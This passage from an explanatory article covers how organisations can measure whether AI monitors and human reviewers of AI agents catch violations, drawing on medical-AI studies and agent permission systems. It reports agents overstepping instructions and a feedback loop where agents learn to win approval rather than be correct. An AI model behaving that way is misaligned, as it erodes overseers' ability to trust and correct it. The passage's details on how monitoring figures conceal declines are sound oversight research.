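The panel's labels aren't necessarily better than the repository's. Before the panel met, its members' kappa was .18 on the five grades and .38 on healthy versus diseased. Their grades were more severe on average than the repository's, and they sometimes gave different final grades to images with identical initial ratings. Dropping 23 images also made a real gain harder to detect. A second statistical test on the remaining 27 did show a significant improvement (p = 0.037), and the repository's labels gave a similarly small gain on those images. Baltay and colleagues claim only that the result was unstable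 across two expert standards, which is all the evidence supports.

The study of teaching videos left open whether people try less hard when they know the AI's answer is coming, and the experiment does help answer that. According to the repository's labels, students' first diagnoses in the AI session were right 60.4% of the time, the same as in the session without AI. At least in this setting, recording a judgment first seems to have captured what people would have decided alone.

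### When the judge and the AI look at the same evidence

A blind judge who sees only what the AI saw tends to miss whatever that evidence doesn't show. *Performance of a deep-learning algorithm for referable thoracic abnormalities on chest radiographs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect in 5,887 people who had both a chest X-ray and a CT scan at Korean health-screening clinics. Relying mainly on the CT scans, specialists found abnormalities that needed follow-up in 618 people. A commercial AI that read only the X-rays flagged 69.6% of those people. Three other radiologists read the same 618 people's X-rays, and at least one saw an abnormality in 405. When only those 405 were counted as abnormal, the AI's sensitivity was 82.7%.

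These percentages imply that the AI also flagged about 95 of the 213 people whose abnormality none of the three radiologists saw. Some of those flags were probably correct by chance, since the AI also flagged 26% of people without an abnormality. The lower figure measures how likely the AI is to find a problem if there is one, which is what a patient wants to know. The higher figure is closer to how well the AI reads an X-ray, which a buyer comparing two tools may reasonably prefer.

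*Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) found that only 55.4% of 3,573 abnormalities on CT were visible on the matching X-ray. Even that figure may be too high, because the readers had already seen the CT scan and could have noticed faint signs they would otherwise have missed.

Most of the dental studies in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* can't separate the two questions. In 34 of the 44 studies, the reference standard was either a person's reading of the same image (33 studies) or unstated (one). None of the 11 studies of AI for three-dimensional scans used a reference independent of the scan. One family of commercial software had a sensitivity of 92.3% against two people's readings of the same X-rays, but 47.9% in another study, against blind readings of three-dimensional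 scans. The two studies also differed in size and patients, so the reference standard may explain only part of the gap.

Such gaps are another reason for an organisation with an agent monitor to give the auditor evidence the monitor didn't have, at least for a sample of cases.

### Checking what happened

Sometimes an evaluator can find out whether an output was right without asking anyone to rate it. In medicine, this may mean using a better test, such as a CT scan or a tissue sample. That test can also be wrong, and people still have to interpret it, but they can do so without seeing the AI's output or the image it used. If only some patients get the test, verification bias is again a risk.

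Researchers can also label cases by later outcomes. Two of the 44 dental studies labelled X-rays by how treatment had turned out three or nine years later. These labels don't depend on anyone's reading of the X-ray, but they test whether the AI predicts recovery, not whether it detects disease present at the time.

Outcomes can mislead if the AI's answer affects them. Suppose the organisation blocks every action that its monitor flags, and later counts an action as a violation only if it caused harm. The 8,000 violations that the monitor caught did no harm because they were blocked. Only the 2,000 that it missed are counted, so its measured sensitivity is zero. Similarly, a warning that leads doctors to treat a patient in time can look like a false alarm. Conversely, if doctors stop treating patients whom an AI expects to die, the resulting deaths will make its predictions look accurate.

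The organisation could avoid this by replaying a random sample of actions, including blocked ones, in an isolated copy of its systems. Whatever the monitor decided, the replay would show which files a command deletes or where it sends data, but not whether the user had given permission.

Running code likewise shows what the code does, however convincing it looks, but tests cover only the behaviour somebody thought to check. In the coding-agent experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the code that ignored customers' refunds had passed the automatic checks. A machine-checked proof covers every case the formal statement describes, and a program verifies each step. People still have to make sure the statement expresses what they meant. For example, a proof that an agent can't write outside its own folder doesn't rule out the agent emailing the folder's contents to a stranger.

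### Writing criteria instead of grades

Tests and proofs still need human judgment, but people can apply it when they write the test, before they see the output. The computer scientist Laura Dietz wants to extend this to work no program can check, such as long written answers. In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026), Dietz accepts that blind grading prevents anchoring but argues that it leaves people without help on a task they do badly. Reducing a long answer to one score is tiring, and graders overlook details. They also change their standards as they go, a problem known as criteria drift. A companion article from the University of New Hampshire, *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, makes an exception for a few groups, such as the well-paid assessors who grade search results for a US standards agency.

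Dietz instead proposes that experts list the information an answer must contain, should contain or should avoid. For a question about the avocado trade, an expert might require an explanation of how rising demand has contributed to crime in Mexico. A language model may tidy the wording of a criterion but may not propose one. The model then checks every answer against every criterion, which is a narrower task than deciding how good the answer is, and a person can easily verify the result.

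Experts draw up the criteria while reading some of the AI systems' answers, so they may miss a point that every system left out. Dietz acknowledges that reading the answers can bias experts, and recommends showing the answers in random order without the systems' names. This prevents favouritism but doesn't supply missing points. The wording of a criterion also affects which answers the model matches to it, so Dietz's tool shows experts the matches before they commit to a wording. It later lets them adjust the weights and check whether the final ranking fits their impression of the systems. If experts adjust the criteria until the ranking feels right, the result again depends on the overall impression that the method was supposed to replace. Dietz describes a prototype and doesn't test whether it evaluates systems more accurately than blind grading does.

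The approach may suit the agent monitor better than it suits essays. "Did the command change a file outside the project?" and "Had the user authorised it?" are easier to answer consistently than "Was this a violation?" An organisation could write such questions before seeing any of the monitor's verdicts, and use a blind audit to check how accurately a language model answers them.

### When the AI is better than its judges

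Clear criteria don't help if nobody can tell whether an output meets them. Suppose a blind judge answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. A flawless AI would score only 90% against this judge, while an AI that reproduced all the judge's mistakes would score 100%. If the AI's errors are independent of the judge's, raising its true accuracy from 95% to 99% raises its measured accuracy only from 86.0% to 89.2%. When the 99% accurate AI disagrees with the judge, the AI is right more than nine times out of ten.

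Showing such a judge the AI's answer and reasoning may provide knowledge that the judge lacks. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested this with 106 freelancers. Each answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they first estimated the probability of each answer. They then read an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

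GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants ended up right 74% of the time without GPT-4's research suggestions and 73% with them, so hours of research did no better than accepting every answer. Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, though less so for those. Some said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as confirmation. But a layperson may find no mistake in an argument about surgery because they don't know where to look. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

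An earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022 had more encouraging results. People working with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that people who answered factual questions correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than people who got them wrong. This suggests that many participants relied on their own knowledge when they could and otherwise deferred to the model.

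Deferring to the AI on questions a judge can't answer can raise the judge's accuracy without any ability to evaluate the AI. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 30% of two-choice questions, and the AI is right 75% of the time on both those questions and the rest. A judge who defers on the rest will be right 82.5% of the time, compared with 65% when guessing on them. But this judge catches only the AI's errors on questions they could already answer, which make up 30% of its errors. If a better AI makes mistakes only on the other questions, the judge will catch none of them, even if the final answers are more accurate.

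Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested simple methods with non-experts, and that little can be concluded from their results about more elaborate methods. One such method is debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a judge. In earlier experiments, debate worked better than a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with a more elaborate method than with a leading model that simply argued for its own best answer.

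Recchia and colleagues also point out that hiding the AI's answer may not be enough if the judge can guess it. Someone deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth about its own goals already knows what the model would claim, and may be inclined to believe it because the model is usually right about other things. An auditor who knows which verdicts a monitor tends to give could lean towards its likely verdict in the same way. The researchers propose this as a question for future experiments and didn't test it. An organisation could start by asking its auditors to record their own verdict and then guess the monitor's. If they guess well even where the monitor turns out to be wrong, hiding its verdict may not have made their judgments fully independent.

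## Monitoring oversight as the AI, the cases and the reviewers change

The results of an audit or experiment go out of date because developers update the agents, users give them new kinds of work, and reviewers get used to the monitor. A full audit every month would be expensive. A figure such as how often reviewers agree with the AI is free to track, but a change in that figure is as ambiguous as the figure itself.

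### A worse monitor and a higher agreement rate

Suppose the 200,000 actions in the running example are one month's work. Over the next year, the agents start using tools that the monitor handles badly, and its sensitivity falls from 80% to 50%. Meanwhile, the reviewers come to rely on the monitor more, and their copying rate rises from 60% to 90%, while everything else stays the same.

| | Before | After |
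|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 95.75% | 98.8% |
| Verdicts overridden each month | 8,500 | 2,305 |
| Violations caught by the final decisions | 80% | 53% |
| Violations missed each month | 2,000 | 4,700 |

The final decisions now catch 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 80% = 53% of violations, yet the figures on the dashboard have improved. Violations are so rare that the monitor's decline hardly affects agreement. If the copying rate had stayed at 60%, agreement would have fallen only to 95.4%, and a rise in copying to 63% would have hidden even that drop.

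Other changes would also bring agreement to about 98.8%.

| What changed | Copying rate | Violations caught by the final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor became flawless and reviewers trusted it more | 80% | 96% |
| Harmless actions became easier to recognise, raising both judges' specificity to 99.3% | 60% | 80% |
| Reviewers got tired and copied more | 89% | 80% |

The analyst also can't tell from how often the monitor flags an action whether its sensitivity has dropped. The flag rate falls from 8.75% to 7.25% when sensitivity drops to 50%, but the log would contain the same four counts if the monitor had not changed, violations had fallen from 5% to 3% of actions, reviewers copied the monitor 90% of the time, and their own specificity had slipped to 93.5%. The final decisions would then miss 1,200 violations a month instead of 4,700.

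Some proposals nevertheless use overrides as an indicator. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, a suggested compliance framework, lists physician overrides alongside the algorithm's false positive and false negative rates. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest that a falling rate of disagreement may reflect growing acquiescence rather than a better agent. However, a better agent would also produce such a fall.

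Reviewers' own skills can change too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, a type of polyp, in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely and 22.4% afterwards. The study only compared results before and after, so something else may have caused the drop. In the running example, if the reviewer's unaided sensitivity fell from 80% to 60% at the original copying rate, the final decisions would catch 72% of violations, but agreement would change by only a quarter of a point.

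### What hospitals track

The qualitative study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* found that most institutions monitored their AI with ad hoc methods. Ten radiologists told Chow and colleagues that they did no monitoring, and most of them had projects that were still at an early stage.

The usual method compares the AI's results with radiologists' reports, but what this measures changes when the AI goes live. Much of the interviewees' experience came from evaluations before that point, when the radiologist writing the report had presumably not seen the AI's result. The comparison then measures agreement with a blind but fallible reader, whereas after the AI goes live the reader has been influenced by its result. In the running example, that difference alone raises the monitor's apparent sensitivity from 39.3% to 75.7%, so a hospital that used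 its earlier figure as a baseline would see an improvement as soon as it switched the AI on.

Some systems give radiologists a button to record whether they agree with the AI after seeing its result. One interviewee objected that "you often click the errors rather than the normals". If the reviewers in the running example recorded every disagreement but only one agreement in five, the apparent agreement rate would be 82% instead of 95.75%. The rate could then rise or fall just because people clicked more or less often. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, 33 users agreed with an AI in 79.2% of 8,406 responses. The same doubt applies to that figure if the users chose which cases to respond to.

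*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 algorithms it built. Volunteer radiologists test each algorithm in their normal work before its full release. After that, the clinic mainly tracks whether the algorithms run and whether people use them. For four of them, radiologists look at the output and click to accept it, send it for correction or reject it. The clinic treats these clicks as a measure of use, which is safer than treating them as a measure of accuracy.

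Counting runs revealed that two algorithms had stopped running, one of them because the description attached to a type of scan had changed. Copying can't hide such a fault, because people can notice missing output without judging its accuracy. The clinic relies on people who have seen the AI's output to report or correct plausible errors. It saves specialists' corrected outlines for three algorithms, but the specialists start from the AI's draft, as the annotators did in the parser experiment. Cook and colleagues describe no blind audit after full release.

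Luis and colleagues tracked how often readers at two British trusts accepted the AI's output. Four readers at each trust judged 18 X-rays per session, always with that output in view. At the trust where acceptance rose, their statistical model implies an increase from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth. The vendors did not update the AI during the study, and the X-rays were a random sample from one collection, so a better AI or steadily easier cases are unlikely explanations. The readers themselves probably changed, though not necessarily for the better. Readers at this trust were fairly junior and fitted the sessions around clinical and on-call duties, while those at the other trust, where acceptance did not rise, were mostly experienced radiographers with time set aside.

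The monitoring service also tracks the incoming images and the AI's outputs, neither of which depends on the readers. Similar checks on the agent monitor would detect the fall in its flagging rate, but they couldn't show whether it was missing more violations or there were fewer to find.

In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) consider a future in which an AI reports normal X-rays with no radiologist involved, which UK rules currently forbid. Hospitals would then have no human reports to compare with the AI's, so Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI called normal. This comes closest to a blind audit, but they don't specify whether the radiologists would know the AI's verdict. Mixing these X-rays unmarked into the ordinary worklist would hide the verdict, which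 a separate list would reveal.

Such a sample measures how many of the AI's "normal" results are wrong. To calculate sensitivity, a hospital would also need to know how many of the flagged X-rays are truly abnormal, but seeing the flag could influence the radiologists who read them.

### What developers of AI agents track

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic reported 97%, so the rejection rate had more than halved, from 7% to 3%. The agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, or users may have read the prompts less carefully.

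The approval rate covers only the actions that still produce a prompt, and the mix of those actions was probably changing too. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created rules that let some commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study, in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users did so more often.

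That selection makes comparisons difficult even in an experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the approval rate for overreaching actions was 67% when policies participants wrote handled some actions, compared with the 40% mentioned earlier. The 67% includes only actions that the policies referred to the user, so it doesn't show that having a policy made people less careful.

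Anthropic got clearer evidence by planting errors. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, it replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers had seen the agent's request, as they would in normal use. They rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Such a decline would barely show in an approval log. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, it would raise the approval rate by about 0.01 percentage points. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so their rejection rates may not apply to ordinary users.

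Anthropic also had a model re-grade real sessions for harm. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manually approved actions and 2.4% of sessions with actions approved by an automated classifier. However, the sample contained only sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged, which is a form of verification bias, so the figures can't show how often harm occurred in other sessions.

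OpenAI has also introduced an AI reviewer that decides whether its coding agent may take actions outside a restricted workspace. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had already approved. Those users hadn't seen the reviewer's verdict, but they had seen the agent's request and may have approved it by reflex. Trębacz and colleagues sensibly treat the 99.1% as a measure of usability, and test safety separately on synthetic dangerous actions. The reviewer blocked 90.3% of the synthetic actions in which the agent overstepped its instructions. The researchers also track approval rates and user overrides in production, but these are ambiguous in the same way as any other agreement figure.

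Even a reviewer who thinks carefully before approving may not be judging what the agent did. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers. They rarely watched agents at work and mostly reviewed the results afterwards, and several treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), another study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference.

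### A monitoring scheme

An organisation can combine the designs from earlier sections into a small permanent programme. For the running example, it might do the following each month.

| Part | Amount each month | What it tracks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind audit | 400 cleared actions and 100 flagged ones | Monitor's sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Planted misses | 50 | Reviewers' catch rate for missed violations | 32% | 8% |
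| Hidden verdicts | 250 | Copying rate | 60% | 90% |
| Agreement | All 200,000 actions | Nothing by itself; a change triggers a larger audit | 95.75% | 98.8% |

Agreement responds fastest of these measures because it uses every case. A sudden rise of three percentage points would stand out within a day. The organisation should investigate rises as well as falls. A steady rate shouldn't reassure it, because a little extra copying can hide a large decline in the monitor.

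The planted misses would show the reviewers' decline within a month, because reviewers would typically catch 16 of the 50 before the change and four after it. The organisation could also plant some false flags to check whether reviewers still release harmless actions.

The hidden verdicts would show within the same month that the cause was more copying. They would show almost nothing about the monitor, because the reviewer's agreement with it in the hidden cases falls only from 89.4% to 88.5%, and detecting that drop reliably would take about 7,400 hidden cases. If the auditor also checks some of the hidden cases, the organisation can track the reviewers' unaided accuracy to see whether they are losing skill.

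Only the blind audit measures the accuracy of the monitor and of the final decisions. To keep the sampling simple, the auditor draws at random from all the cases the monitor cleared and all those it flagged, whatever the reviewer decided. If each investigation takes 20 minutes, 500 of them would take one full-time employee about a month.

### How long a decline takes to detect

A simple warning rule is to sound an alarm whenever the auditor finds nine or more violations among the cleared actions in a month. At 80% sensitivity, 1.1% of cleared actions are violations, so an auditor who checks 400 a month finds 4.4 on average. At 50% sensitivity, the average is 10.8. The chance of an alarm in a given month is 3.5% at 80% sensitivity and 75% at 50%. After a fall to 50%, the average wait for an alarm is therefore 1/0.75, or about 1.3 months.

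The next table gives the average wait for three audit rates, assuming that the auditor is always right and the drop happens all at once. In each row, the threshold allows a false alarm about once every two to three years.

| Cleared actions checked each month | Alarm at | Fall to 70% | Fall to 60% | Fall to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 violations | 12 months | 5.7 months | 3.5 months |
| 400 | 9 violations | 4.7 months | 2.0 months | 1.3 months |
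| 1,600 | 26 violations | 1.9 months | 1.1 months | 1.0 month |

A small audit can therefore detect a collapse fairly soon but may take most of a year to detect a fall of ten points. A gradual decline would take even longer.

An alarm can go off because violations have become more common, even if the monitor hasn't got worse. If violations doubled to 10% of actions and the monitor stayed the same, the 400 checks would find about nine violations. The organisation should respond with a larger audit of flagged and cleared actions. The audit of 3,500 cases described earlier could distinguish a sensitivity of 50% from one of 80%.

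For routine reporting, the organisation can pool several months of checks. A month's 500 checks give a standard error of about 8 points for sensitivity, a quarter's about 4.5, and a year's just over 2. The analyst should weight each month's results by that month's totals, add up the estimated numbers of caught and missed violations, and then calculate sensitivity. Averaging the monthly percentages would give too much influence to months in which the auditor happened to find no missed violations and sensitivity was estimated at 100%.

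Pooling several months of results makes the figure steadier but slower to respond to change. Two months at 80% and one at 50% combine to 70%, which understates the current problem. After a known change, such as a new version of the monitor or a new rule, the analyst should start a new series.

A cumulative sum chart is a useful compromise. Each month, the analyst adds the number of missed violations found to a running total and subtracts a reference value, set between a normal count and a worrying one. The analyst resets the total to zero if it falls below zero, and raises an alarm if it passes a limit. Several slightly bad months can therefore trigger an alarm even if none would alone. Luis and colleagues used charts of this type to track readers' agreement and the AI's outputs. Audit results would be a better input because they measure errors directly.

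The organisation also has to keep the records. At one of the two trusts, the monitoring platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted it, so they could analyse the images and AI outputs from only one trust.

### When people respond to the figures

Monitoring can change the behaviour it measures. Mitchell and colleagues warn that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure may become unreliable once people treat it as a target. Reviewers could meet a demand to override at least 4% of verdicts by rejecting some at random, and if managers rewarded high agreement, they could simply copy the AI's verdicts.

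Developers can cause a similar problem. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve an agent's output, developers count the approvals as success, and further training makes the agent better at getting approval. Reviewers would agree with the agent more and more often, but its output might only become more confident and easier to skim, not more correct.

Even training meant to improve the monitor changes which errors remain. In the earlier example, the monitor missed 600 blatant violations and 1,400 subtle ones. Reviewers caught 60% of the blatant ones and 20% of the subtle ones. If developers train the monitor on the reviewers' corrections and it stops missing blatant violations, the reviewers' overall catch rate for missed violations falls from 32% to 20%, even though they are as careful as before.

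If the planted errors kept their old mix, the measured catch rate would stay at 32%. Reviewers would correct 280 of the 1,400 remaining misses, and the organisation would estimate the total at 280/0.32 = 875. It should therefore keep updating its planted errors to match the errors recently found in the blind audit.
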